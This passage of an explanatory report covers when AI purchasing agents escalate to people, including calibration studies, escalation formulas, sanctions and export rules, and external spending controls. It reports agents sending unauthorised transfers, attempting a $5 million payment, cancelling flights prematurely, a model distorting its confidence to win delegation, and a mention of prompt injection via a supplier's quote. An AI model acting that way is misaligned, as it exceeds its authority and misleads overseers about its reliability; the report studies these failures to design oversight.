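For Qwen, neither change did much alone. With reasoning, Qwen made better predictions but escalated less, which cancelled the gain. Combining the two changes helped both models, although the runs with more reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250. In the best result, about one choice in eight was still wrong.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B further on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, however, correct choices fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan data. The model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct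 arithmetic with it. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

So the training taught the model a calculation, but not how often its answers were right. A purchasing system can do the calculation in a line of ordinary code. The accuracy figure is harder to get, and an agent choosing between two bearings isn't given it.

### Do newer models judge better?

The eight models in *Act or Escalate?* were small or already old by late 2026, and they made simple yes-or-no predictions. Tests of newer models cover different tasks, but they do not suggest the problem goes away as models improve.

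Lei and colleagues gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined, and weighted each error by the seriousness of its consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62.4% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5 declined 79.6%, and its overall score was slightly lower than GPT-5's. Reminding models to consider the risk of each question helped two of the four tested substantially and the other two hardly at all. Small differences between scores mean little, because other language models judged how serious the errors were and their ranking agreed only moderately with a human ranking.

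In a test closer to purchasing, *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 263 pairs of tasks to 17 models that could take actions in simulated software. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single changed detail means it should stop or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for stopping or asking.

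The models were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sent unauthorised $500 transfers after noting that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a lack of simulated funds stopped the payment. In tasks where the problem emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the warning sign in a tool's output, so a better search for information would not have helped in those cases.

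A company might instead ask the agent how sure it is and apply the threshold itself. That requires good calibration, the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. Calibration varies a great deal by model and by task:

- In a chart-reading quiz by Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol was on average 97.9% sure and right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 97.8% sure and right 84.3% of the time. Claude Fable 5 erred the other way, at 89.3% sure and 97.1% right.
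- *AgentTime* (2026) asked models to predict their own scores on programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, so well matched on charts, gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 mostly underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.
- *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight of its models overconfident on one benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, and its confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points.
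- In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model put its chance of success at 77% after finishing tasks of which it had completed 22%. Asking models to look for bugs in their work tended to give better estimates than asking whether it was right.

An agent that is overconfident by 10 percentage points cannot apply a 99.2% threshold, but it may still be useful for ranking orders from doubtful to safe.

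Applying the threshold outside the model does help. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a stated penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure, about the level that a $5,000 cap requires. The models still answered almost everything. When the researchers applied the rule themselves to each model's stated confidence on a set of very hard questions, all ten models scored better. But all ten still scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered, because their stated confidence was too high.

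Frequent escalation isn't proof of good judgment either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested small open models that were told to answer only if their confidence met a stated threshold. Adding an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstentions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then changed almost nothing. A purchasing agent that asks about half its orders may also be reacting to a phrase in its prompt, and a small edit could suddenly change how often it asks. Before trusting an agent's escalations, the manufacturer could change the stated cost of an error and see whether the agent asks more or less often.

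### Asking partway through a task

So far we have assumed that the agent finishes its work before deciding whether to ask. But a real purchasing task may take dozens of steps, and the agent may become less sure along the way, for example when the part number on the requisition does not match the supplier's catalogue. It then has to choose between escalating at once and working on in the hope of resolving the doubt, which mathematicians call a stopping problem.

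Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses it for a cheap "junior" model that can hand its work to a stronger "senior" one. A human reviewer can stand in for the senior model in the formula. At each step the junior has a current estimate *B* of the chance that it will eventually succeed. Let *q* be the chance that the senior gets the answer right, *k* the cost of each further step, and *r* the number of steps left. Escalating now costs *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*. Finishing the job alone costs *r* × *k* + (1 − *B*) × *L*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

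*B* < *q* − *c*/*L* + *rk*/*L*

With a perfect reviewer and no steps left, this becomes the basic rule. A less reliable reviewer lowers the threshold, because asking helps less. Suppose a wrong order would cost $1,000, a review costs $40, the reviewer is right 99% of the time, and the agent has 20 steps left at ten cents each. The threshold is then 95.2%, and the remaining steps account for 0.2 percentage points of it.

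The formula compares asking now with never asking, so it leaves out the option of asking later. An agent that is 90% sure it has found the right bearing falls below the threshold, but its next step may be to open the supplier's data sheet, which costs ten cents and could settle the question. When steps are cheap and informative, the agent should tolerate more doubt early in the task than the formula allows.

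Shaikh finds the best policy by working backwards from the last step, and proves that every step has a threshold for *B*. The agent should escalate below it and continue above it. At the last step, the threshold is *q* − *c*/*L*. Before that, it can rise or fall from one step to the next, depending on the costs.

These results rest on assumptions that real tasks violate. They assume that, given whether the agent will succeed, the evidence from each step is independent of the evidence from earlier steps. But an agent that misreads a part number at step 3 will find the wrong part's price and stock level consistent with that number at steps 4 and 5. The results also assume that the senior is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks, although agents tend to escalate the hard ones.

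In Shaikh's simulation, where the assumptions held, the simple formula escalated 68% of tasks and reached 93.4% accuracy. The full policy escalated 40%, reached 96.0% accuracy and cost less. Shaikh then changed some of the tasks that the junior would fail so that they gave the same signals as successes. When 30% of the failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and escalations fell from 47% of tasks to 37% because the agent did not ask about errors it was sure of. Shaikh also proves that, with the simple formula's threshold, the extra cost of a poor estimate is at most *L* times the average gap between the agent's estimate and the true probability, so better estimates matter more than more sophisticated rules about when to stop.

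Shaikh's test with real models is small. A coding model with 1.5 billion parameters worked on 257 programming tasks and could hand over to one with 7 billion. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone. With a fixed threshold checked during the work, the pair solved 74.7%, and the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through. The pair produced about as much output as the small model did alone, because the small model abandoned hopeless attempts early. But the larger model's output costs more to produce, so this comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The test also used one constant threshold, so it did not try the policy that the proof supports. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, so no escalation rule could have helped with those.

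Shaikh's model penalizes a wrong answer only at the end, but a purchasing agent can do damage partway through a task. Liu and colleagues saw seven models cancel a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A purchasing agent could similarly cancel a late delivery before checking that another supplier has the part. The threshold therefore has to apply before each step that is hard to undo, with *L* set to the harm that step could do.

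Models may also get better at recognising when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from the company Scale AI, gives agents tasks with missing or contradictory information that they discover only as they work. Leading coding agents were poor at judging when to ask. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask relevant questions improved its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over to other kinds of task.

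### Confidence or fixed rules?

Most companies simplify the basic rule by setting a maximum amount or a minimum confidence instead of calculating an expected loss for every order. A maximum amount is right if every order is equally likely to be wrong, and a minimum confidence is right if every mistake costs the same.

Neither condition holds for the manufacturer. Suppose it buys the same $7,200 batch of steel every month and the agent gets such orders wrong once in a thousand times. The expected loss is at most $7.20, so a $40 review costs more than it saves, but the $5,000 limit requires one. If the agent orders a $3,000 valve of a type it has never bought, with a 10% chance of choosing the wrong one, the expected loss is up to $300, yet the order goes through without review.

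A minimum confidence threshold would catch the valve if the agent reported low confidence. It would miss an agent that confidently reads "box of ten" as "each", or one that has followed an instruction hidden in a supplier's quote. The threshold also makes the agent's reported confidence determine whether it can proceed without asking. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model's report influenced whether the user would delegate to it, and the model distorted the report at nearly every level of belief, even when the set-up guaranteed that its own estimate was accurate. A purchasing agent that has to finish orders quickly could have a similar incentive to report high confidence.

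*LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) compares fixed rules alone with fixed rules plus a language model's confidence. The system helps salespeople revise price quotes, so it works for the seller, while the manufacturer's agent works for the buyer. Code sends a decision to a manager whenever the profit margin is below 5% or the discount exceeds 8%. Otherwise, a language model proposes a decision with a confidence estimate, and low-confidence decisions go to the salesperson.

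The test covered 1,512 simulated decisions. The fixed rules sent 643 to a manager. The other 869 included 49 risky ones that the rules missed, where a change in costs would push the margin below 5% the next day. Adding confidence brought 34 of those 49 to a person, 11 through the manager and 23 through the salesperson, but still missed 15. It also sent managers 90 unnecessary escalations.

Counting the salespeople as well, 348 decisions that the fixed rules would have let through now went to a person, or about ten for every risky one. At $40 each, these reviews cost roughly $410 per risky decision, so the extra checking makes sense if a bad quote costs more than that and the person recognises the problem. They may not recognise it, because the risk depended on the next day's costs, which nobody could know.

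The source of the confidence figure also mattered. Liu and Du read it from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, and it differed from the model's accuracy by 1.6 points on average. When they asked the same model to state its confidence as a number, the average difference was 12.5 points. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so a company may have only the less accurate stated figure. A correction fitted to one kind of decision may also fail on another, so an agent calibrated on office supplies would need new checks before it bought machine parts. When Moon adjusted confidence using one set of trivia questions, the adjusted threshold did worse on a second set than simply telling the models they could abstain.

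A third approach is to run several tests and escalate if any one fails. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) lets software act alone only when it passes every test, including separate ones for confidence and authority, so high confidence cannot make up for a lack of authority. The $45,000 order in *Think Before You Act* similarly met two grounds for escalation, its price and the agent's inability to undo it, and the second would have mattered for a cheap order too.

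The weakness of this approach is the number of false alarms. If three independent tests each flag 10% of good orders, together they flag 27%. Five such tests flag 41%, and the reviewer spends much of the week approving good orders. A company that cannot review every flagged order has to choose among them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) recommends weighing not only the chance of error but also the impact, the cost of review and whether a reviewer can still change the outcome. A doubtful order that the supplier has already shipped may deserve less review time than a slightly safer one that has not shipped.

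Liu and Du's system sensibly gives fixed rules priority over the model's confidence. Low confidence can send extra decisions to a person, but high confidence can never release a decision that the rules have stopped. If the manufacturer did the same, an overconfident agent would still have to escalate every order above $5,000, and an agent with low confidence about the $3,000 valve could ask about that as well.

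## Cross-border and other high-impact decisions

An agent can do serious damage without spending any money. Suppose the manufacturer's agent requests a quote for a machined part by emailing the engineering drawing to a workshop abroad. Neither spending cap applies because no order exists yet, but the company has disclosed a design and may have broken export law.

A company could in principle include such harm in *L*, the loss from a wrong decision in the basic escalation rule, but nobody can estimate the cost of a leaked drawing separately for every email. Companies therefore add triggers that make the agent escalate whatever the purchase price.

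### Tests other than price

The manufacturer might use six.

| Test | The agent escalates when | A cheap example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | The company cannot cancel or return the item at a known cost | A $900 part that the supplier cuts to order |
| Legal exposure | A mistake could break a law or lead to a claim | $300 of solvent that needs a storage permit |
| Effect on outsiders | Somebody outside the company would bear the cost of a mistake | Cancelling an order after a small supplier has bought the steel |
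| New supplier | The company has never dealt with the seller | A $150 trial order |
| Production | A wrong or late item would stop a line | A $15 fuse for the only furnace |
| Sensitive data | The seller would receive personal or confidential data | A free quote that requires a drawing |

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything above limits users set for themselves. It counts payments and messages to outsiders as irreversible, so a purchasing agent could do little on its own if a company required approval for all of them. But IMDA also describes a level of autonomy at which a person approves only critical steps, such as a payment above a preset amount, and the manufacturer's $5,000 cap fits that level.

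An order can become harder to reverse as it proceeds. The agent can easily delete a draft, but IMDA warns that an action is hard to undo once it creates further obligations, as a contract or sale does. If the supplier allows free cancellation until 5 p.m., a person can check the order after the agent places it but before that deadline. If the supplier starts cutting metal at once, a person has to check the order before the agent places it.

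The test for unusual behaviour can catch mistakes that nobody thought to list. IMDA gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The same test, applied to quantities, would stop the order for 160 bearings instead of 40, which the manufacturer's cap allows.

Harm to outsiders is easy to overlook because it does not appear in the buyer's accounts. In an example from Zhang, an agent buys at index-linked prices during a price spike, and the invoices come in 12% outside the expected range. The supplier considers the order valid, but the buyer's staff argue that the agent had no authority to pay so much. A small supplier may wait a long time for its money during the dispute.

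A company can sometimes remove the risk to sensitive data instead of escalating the decision to a person. IMDA describes a payroll agent from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company that keeps salaries and bank details in a sealed hardware environment. The agent works with employee reference codes and never receives the underlying data, so nobody can trick it into revealing that data. The manufacturer could similarly let its agent request quotes by part number and have a separate system attach the drawing only for suppliers that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

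### The standard lane and the human gate

Companies turn these tests into a routing rule. The consultancy Oliver Wyman's article *How agentic AI can transform procurement* divides procurement into "lanes", or slices of work with clear inputs, rules and expected outcomes. Standard requests go through without a person, while people supervise riskier or unusual work at a "human gate". For the manufacturer, the standard lane might cover repeat orders for listed parts from listed suppliers, at close to the last price paid. Any one trigger would send an order to the human gate.

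The routing works best when ordinary software can look up the answer to each test. A database can show whether a supplier is on the list, whether engineers have marked a part as essential to production, and which country the goods will ship from. Asking the agent whether an order might cause serious harm is less reliable, because models often act when they should stop. People can make most of these judgments in advance, once for each part and each supplier.

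The records will have gaps. IMDA recommends refusing by default when an agent attempts a new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy, and the same rule should apply when a field in the parts database is blank. Otherwise the agent could order the furnace fuse without review just because no engineer had marked it.

An earlier approval may also be unsuitable for a similar later request. CodeBuddy, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Tencent and another of IMDA's cases, can require fresh approval when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks riskier. By the same reasoning, an order to an approved supplier should leave the standard lane if the goods now ship from a different country.

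### What a border adds

A foreign order can fail several tests at once. Zhang describes one transaction involving a US procurement system, a supplier under EU commercial law, a logistics provider in Asia and payment through a third jurisdiction. Zhang argues that software should apply each legal system's constraints when the agent commits the company to the transaction, because discovering them during a dispute is too late.

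A spending cap should apply to the landed cost of imported goods, which includes freight and duty. One supplier may quote $4,200 at the factory gate, leaving the buyer to pay $1,650 in freight and duty, while another may quote $5,850 delivered with duty paid. The buyer pays the same total either way, but a $5,000 cap on the quoted price would stop only the second order.

The tariff on an imported product depends on how customs officials classify it and on its country of origin, which is generally where it was made, even if the seller is based elsewhere. A German distributor, for example, may sell a bearing made in China. If the agent cannot establish the origin, it should use the highest tariff that might apply. The importer is also responsible to customs for the origin it declares, so an error can lead to a penalty as well as a larger bill.

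**Currency.** A dollar cap needs a rule for orders in other currencies. The company should choose one source of exchange rates and fix the rate for a set period, for example every Monday for the week. Suppose the cap is $5,000 and a part costs €3,200, with the euro at $1.12, a 25% tariff and $500 in freight. The landed cost is $4,980, so the agent may order the part. If the euro rises by half a percent, the landed cost exceeds the cap. With a live rate, an agent that resubmitted a rejected order every hour might eventually get it through.

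A fixed exchange rate does not account for changes between the order and a payment 30 days later, so the company can add a margin. A 3% margin on the price and duty would bring this order to $5,114, and the agent would have to escalate it. Once the agent places an order, the amount counted against the weekly cap should stay the same, or a change in the exchange rate could push the total over the cap without any new purchase. A subsidiary that buys mostly in euros would do better with a cap in euros.

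In another of Zhang's examples, a shortage leads a procurement platform to move orders for electronic components to a second supplier, within its preset tolerances. The parts arrive on time but under a different warranty and different dispute procedures, which becomes a problem weeks later when defects increase. Buying from another country can also change which contract law applies. If the manufacturer orders from a German supplier and the contract does not specify a governing law, the United Nations convention on international sales will normally apply, because Germany and the manufacturer's country have both joined it.

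Foreign orders also cost more to undo. Suppose the manufacturer orders the wrong $4,200 part from a foreign supplier. The supplier refunds the full price, but the manufacturer pays $600 for freight each way and cannot recover $1,050 in duty, so it loses $2,250. If a domestic supplier charged a 20% restocking fee, the loss would be $840. If a review costs $40, the agent's confidence in the order would need to be at least 98.2% for the foreign supplier and 95.2% for the domestic one to justify skipping the review.

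**Data transfer.** EU law restricts sending personal data, such as the contact details of a supplier's staff, to countries outside the European Economic Area. An agent could send such data without placing an order, by passing it to a language model that runs in one of those countries. A reviewer who sees only purchase orders would miss the transfer, so the company has to address the restriction when it chooses where the model runs.

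### Small orders and large penalties

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers sanctions on listed people, companies, governments and territories. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a US person can in many cases face a civil penalty without knowing, or having reason to know, that a transaction broke the rules (strict liability). In January 2025, the maximum penalty for each violation of the statute behind most US sanctions was $377,700, about 90 times the price of a $4,200 order.

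Intent still affects the punishment. In a criminal case, the government must typically show that the violation was wilful or knowing, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a legal guide. In civil cases, OFAC considers how much the company knew and whether it had a serious compliance programme, and it sometimes takes no action or only sends a cautionary letter. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* include a schedule of amounts based on transaction value. The amount is $1,000 for transactions below $1,000 and $10,000 at the next step, which covers a $4,200 order.

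If a violation would cost $10,000, a purchasing agent should seek a $40 review when the chance of a violation is above 1 in 250. At the maximum penalty, the threshold is about 1 in 9,400. Both calculations assume that the reviewer would catch the problem, and they leave out legal fees and reputational damage.

An AI agent also complicates the question of what a company knew. If the agent's log records a partial match with a sanctions list and the agent places the order anyway, OFAC could argue that the company had reason to know.

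The software needs data on suppliers' owners as well as their names, because OFAC's 50 Percent Rule extends sanctions to any entity in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, directly or indirectly, even if the entity is not on the list. If one blocked person owns 30% of a supplier and another owns 25%, the supplier is blocked too. OFAC also updates its lists frequently, so the company should screen a supplier again at each order, even if it approved the supplier long ago. Domestic suppliers need screening too, because the lists are not limited to foreign addresses.

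Export controls mainly restrict which goods and technology may leave a country, and for what use. A buyer's foreign supplier may need a licence from its own government to ship a part, and the buyer may need one to send a controlled drawing abroad or return a faulty component for repair.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the US statute behind most export licensing, allows a civil penalty of $300,000 (since raised for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties require wilfulness, but a US appeals court held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), under an earlier statute, that the government could impose civil export penalties without proving knowledge. The emailed drawing could therefore cost the manufacturer as much as its agent is allowed to spend in 12 weeks.

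### Replacing a late part from abroad

Suppose the manufacturer is a US company, and its domestic supplier reports that a pump part will be two weeks late. The agent finds the same part abroad for $4,200. Assume a 25% tariff adds $1,050 and freight adds $600. The company has not bought from this seller before, and the seller's name partly matches an entry on a sanctions list.

| Step | What the agent finds | Rule that fires | What happens |
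|---|---|---|---|
| Check the quote | $4,200 | None | The agent continues |
| Add duty and freight | $5,850 | Spending cap per order | A manager with enough authority must approve the amount |
| Look up the seller | Not on the supplier list | New supplier | Purchasing staff must vet the seller, because the agent may never add one |
| Screen the seller | Partial name match | Sanctions | The order stops until a compliance officer resolves the match |
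| Plan to cancel the late domestic order | The supplier may not reinstate it | Reversibility | The domestic order stays open until a person approves cancelling it |

Three people may have to approve the purchase for different reasons, and none can approve on another's behalf. A manager authorized to spend $50,000 still cannot clear a sanctions match. The manufacturer would do well to run the sanctions check first, because a true match makes price and vetting irrelevant.

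The compliance officer then has to find out whether the seller is the party on the list. OFAC tells organisations to assess all the available information, which may require further research. The officer might compare the full legal name, address, registration number and owners. If the names share only two common words and everything else differs, the purchase can continue to the other approvals. If the match is real, the rules for that sanctions programme determine what the company must do. It may have to freeze property in which the sanctioned party has an interest, or it may only have to refuse the transaction. OFAC requires a report within 10 business days in either case, so an agent that moves on to the next seller without reporting the match could leave the company in breach.

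Whether the spending cap stops an order can depend on facts the agent may have only from the seller. With $600 of freight, any tariff above about 4.8% brings this order over $5,000. If the seller claimed a tariff-free origin, the landed cost would be $4,800 and the cap would not stop the order. The new-supplier and sanctions rules would still apply, which is a good reason to keep them separate from the cap.

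### Should a person see every foreign order?

Josh Medow, who runs Mercury, a company that ships medical devices and biological samples, told TechTarget that he does not plan to use AI autonomously where many parties and complex judgments are involved. His example was a flight delay on a shipment from Boston to London. Somebody may need to find another carrier, weigh the options for the customer, update the customs broker and notify the recipient. The shipment can fail if an agent gets just one of these steps wrong.

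David Vallejo, who heads digital supply chain work at the software company SAP, told TechTarget that businesses still want a person to approve decisions that involve several companies and affect promises to customers. He thinks the technology is ahead of customers' trust and that agents can make many lower-impact decisions without human involvement. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, a supply-chain software company, was more cautious and said that agents have trouble in conditions their designers didn't plan for. These are opinions from interviews, not measurements, and both speakers work for companies that sell such software.

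The argument for more autonomy is that waiting also costs money. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, say agents can cut the time to detect and respond to a disruption from days to minutes. They cite an estimate that supply-chain disruptions cost $86 billion in 2025. Metzger works for SAP, and the article reports no test of the faster response. It acknowledges that a poorly governed system can make wrong decisions faster and on a larger scale, and that companies with similar data and software might all rush to the same suppliers.

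If the manufacturer loses $2,000 in production each day it lacks the pump part, and the compliance officer takes two days to answer, the delay costs $4,000, almost as much as the part. That may justify a higher emergency spending cap or a compliance officer on call at weekends, but not skipping the sanctions check, because an order to a blocked company is illegal even when it is urgent.

Reviewing every foreign order takes time and money even when it doesn't cause a disruption. Suppose the manufacturer places 40 foreign orders a week, and 34 of them are repeat orders from suppliers it has already vetted, with no sanctions match and no change in the goods or route. Reviewing all 40 at $40 each takes 20 hours and costs $1,600, while reviewing only the other six takes three hours and costs $240. If a violation would cost $10,000, the 34 extra reviews save money only if they catch violations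 in more than 1 in 250 of those orders, which seems unlikely for suppliers the company has already vetted.

For a company with good records, the better policy is therefore to let software clear repeat orders and escalate near-matches, new suppliers and changed routes. A company that does not know who owns its suppliers or where they make their goods should have a person review every foreign order, because its software cannot identify the routine ones.

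A company can avoid much of the conflict between speed and caution by doing its checks early. Gieger and Metzger recommend settling who may decide what, and at which thresholds, before a disruption occurs. The manufacturer could vet two foreign sellers of the pump part in a quiet month, agree on terms with them and record the tariff. If the domestic supplier later ran late, the agent would only need to repeat the sanctions check and stay within the cap. Medow's shipment is harder to prepare for because the right response depends on which flights, brokers and customers are available that day.

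### What public rules require

Singapore's government announced its framework for AI agents in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. IMDA asks companies to limit risks before deployment, make people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. It leaves each company to decide which purchases need approval. The manufacturer could follow the framework and still let its agent place routine foreign orders, as long as it had assessed the risks and placed checkpoints before more serious orders.

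The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its human-oversight duty, in Article 14, covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company cannot meet this duty just by telling staff to check the output, because the system itself has to make the check possible.

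The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Even then, the duty will not cover ordinary purchasing. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its purpose falls under one of eight headings, which the legal website datenrecht.ch lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. An agent that orders bearings fits none of them. The border-control heading concerns the movement of people, not customs duty.

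A water or electricity company might worry about the critical infrastructure heading. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the question under the European Commission's draft guidelines is whether a system directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. An agent that buys spare pumps would not normally do that, though one that shut off a failing pump might. Under the July regulation, a system intended solely for automation or efficiency does not perform a safety function.

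Employment is the more likely exception. The employment heading includes access to self-employment, and the European Commission's examples include a tool that recruiters use to find contractors online. The manufacturer's agent would not become high-risk by buying welding rods, but it might if it ranked individual freelance welders. The company should therefore get legal advice before it lets the agent choose people as well as buy goods, even if every contract is under $5,000.

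## Enforcing limits outside the model

The simplest way to limit the manufacturer's agent is to instruct it to spend no more than $5,000 per order and $25,000 per week, and to buy only from existing suppliers. The model will usually comply, but instructions can't guarantee this, because the supervisor's request, the supplier's emails and everything else in the task can affect how the model applies them. If a production line will stop on Friday and the only quote is for $5,200, the model may treat the order as an exception to the limit.

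Ordinary software can enforce the same limit. A program that compares a $5,200 order with a $5,000 limit gets the same result every time, however urgent the order is. This works only if every order must go through that program, so the agent should not also have a company card number or a password that lets it buy directly. In the design Blackburn and colleagues describe, an agent may compare invoices, prepare terms and propose a payment, but separate software controls the bank account and makes the final decision.

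Stating the limits in the agent's instructions is still useful. An agent told its cap wastes less time preparing orders that the software will stop, and it can warn the supervisor early that a purchase will need a manager's approval.

### One order through the check

Suppose the agent wants to order the 40 bearings at $30 each. It sends a proposal to a policy service, a program that stores the company's limits and that the agent cannot change. The service then does the following:

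1. It works out the amount, $1,200, from the quantity and price in the order itself, not from the agent's description of it.
2. It looks up the supplier in the company's own list.
3. It reads the week's running total, say $18,000, from its own ledger.
4. It compares these facts with the limits, then allows, escalates or refuses the order.
5. It records the proposal, the limits in force, the result and the reason.

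The bearings would bring the total to $19,200, so the service allows the order. Other proposals could turn out differently.

| Proposal | Running total | Result | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,200 of steel from a listed supplier | $3,000 | Escalate | Above the cap per order |
| $3,000 valve from a listed supplier | $23,000 | Escalate | Would take the week past $25,000 |
| $1,200 of bearings, with payment to a new bank account | $18,000 | Refuse | The agent may never change bank details |
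| $1,200 of bearings from a listed supplier | Ledger unavailable | Refuse for now | No running total |

A recorded reason is more useful than a bare yes or no because the agent's next step depends on it. The agent should ask a manager about the steel, but only wait and try again when the ledger is down. Blackburn and colleagues suggest eight possible outcomes instead of three. These distinguish, for example, between an order the agent has no authority to place, one the law prohibits, and one held because the supplier's records are out of date.

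The permission must also apply only to the exact order that the service checked, because someone could change the quantity or the bank account between the check and the payment. Blackburn and colleagues address this with a digest, a short code computed from the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency and other important details. Changing any of these produces a different digest. The service issues a single-use permission that is tied to the digest and expires within seconds or minutes. The payment software then recomputes the digest from the instruction it is about to send. In one of their examples, a supplier's account number changes after a finance director approves a $60,000 wire transfer. The digests no longer match, so the payment needs a new check and new approvals.

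When the payment system does not reply, the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through. If it tries again, the company may pay twice. Blackburn and colleagues require the software to find out what happened to the first attempt before it submits another.

These checks need not slow purchasing much. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a service built at eBay that checks signed payment authorisations. In simulation, each check took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. A manufacturer that places a few dozen orders a week would not notice the delay, although a live search of sanctions lists could take longer.

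### Several agents, one budget

Agents that share a spending cap can exceed it if the software checks several orders against the same remaining budget, and the possible overspend grows with the number of agents. Suppose ten agents share a cap of $100,000 a week and have together spent $96,000 when each proposes a $4,000 order at the same moment. If the software reads the total for all ten orders before recording any of them, it approves every order because each appears to bring the total to exactly $100,000. The week's spending then reaches $136,000.

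The remedy is again to check the budget and reserve the money in one step, which programmers call an atomic operation. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines four protocols and lists 18 security properties that such systems need, including that spending must stay within budget even when requests arrive at the same time.

At this point, the ledger records a reservation, which becomes actual spending when the order goes out. The service releases the reservation if the supplier rejects the order. If nobody knows whether the order went out, the reservation has to stay until somebody finds out.

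Blackburn and colleagues also reserve the money for an escalated order before asking anyone to approve it, so that another agent cannot spend it in the meantime. But a $4,000 order waiting for a manager over the weekend then blocks $4,000 of other purchases. An expiry time on the reservation would limit this, but the running total would then need to be checked again if approval came late.

### A limit that other companies can check

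The policy service runs inside the manufacturer's own systems, so neither the supplier that receives an AI agent's order nor the company that processes the payment can see it. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets them check a mandate, a digitally signed record of what an agent may buy or pay.

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. It has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes open standards for logging in and proving identity. According to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the move keeps AP2 independent of any one platform.

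Version 0.2 of AP2 appears to be the newest. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the documentation of a companion shopping protocol, still refers to it and notes that AP2's own documents are inconsistent about which signature methods are acceptable. Work at FIDO was continuing in September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for chip cards, was collecting comments on a separate framework for card payments by agents. A company that adopts AP2 now should therefore expect changes and few examples to follow. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment of version 0.2 to study, so they built their own.

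The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles.

| Role | What it does | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, assembles the order and makes the purchase | The manufacturer's purchasing agent |
| Trusted surface | Shows a person the mandate and obtains consent before signing | The purchasing manager's approval screen |
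| Merchant | Provides the final order terms and completes the sale | The bearing supplier |
| Credential provider | Supplies a payment credential limited to the purchase | The manufacturer's bank or card provider |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment | The supplier's payment company |

One company can fill several roles if it carries out the duties of each. AP2 is designed for a shopping agent run by a language model, but it forbids language models in the trusted surface. The other three roles may use models, but their checks must run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input. The reason, as with the policy service, is that AP2 treats any agent run by a language model as a potential attacker.

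A mandate is either a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent buys, or a payment mandate, which covers the payment. Both types can be open or closed. An open mandate sets constraints on purchases that nobody has specified yet, while a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. If a person is present, they see the final order and approve the closed mandates. If the agent works alone, a person approves open mandates in advance and the agent signs the closed ones.

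For the bearings, the autonomous version would work like this:

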